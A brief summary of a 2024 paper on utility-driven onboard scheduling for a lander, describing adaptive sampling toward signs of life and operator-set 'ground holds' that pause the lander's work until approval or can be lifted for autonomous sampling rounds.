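*A Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution* (Russino, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to adjust a lander's freedom during the mission. In one of the paper's reference missions, the lander takes up to three samples at a site while the results show possible signs of life, and moves to another site after a negative result. Operators can set a "ground hold" that stops the work at chosen points until they approve the next step. They can also remove these holds and let the lander go through several rounds of sampling by itself.
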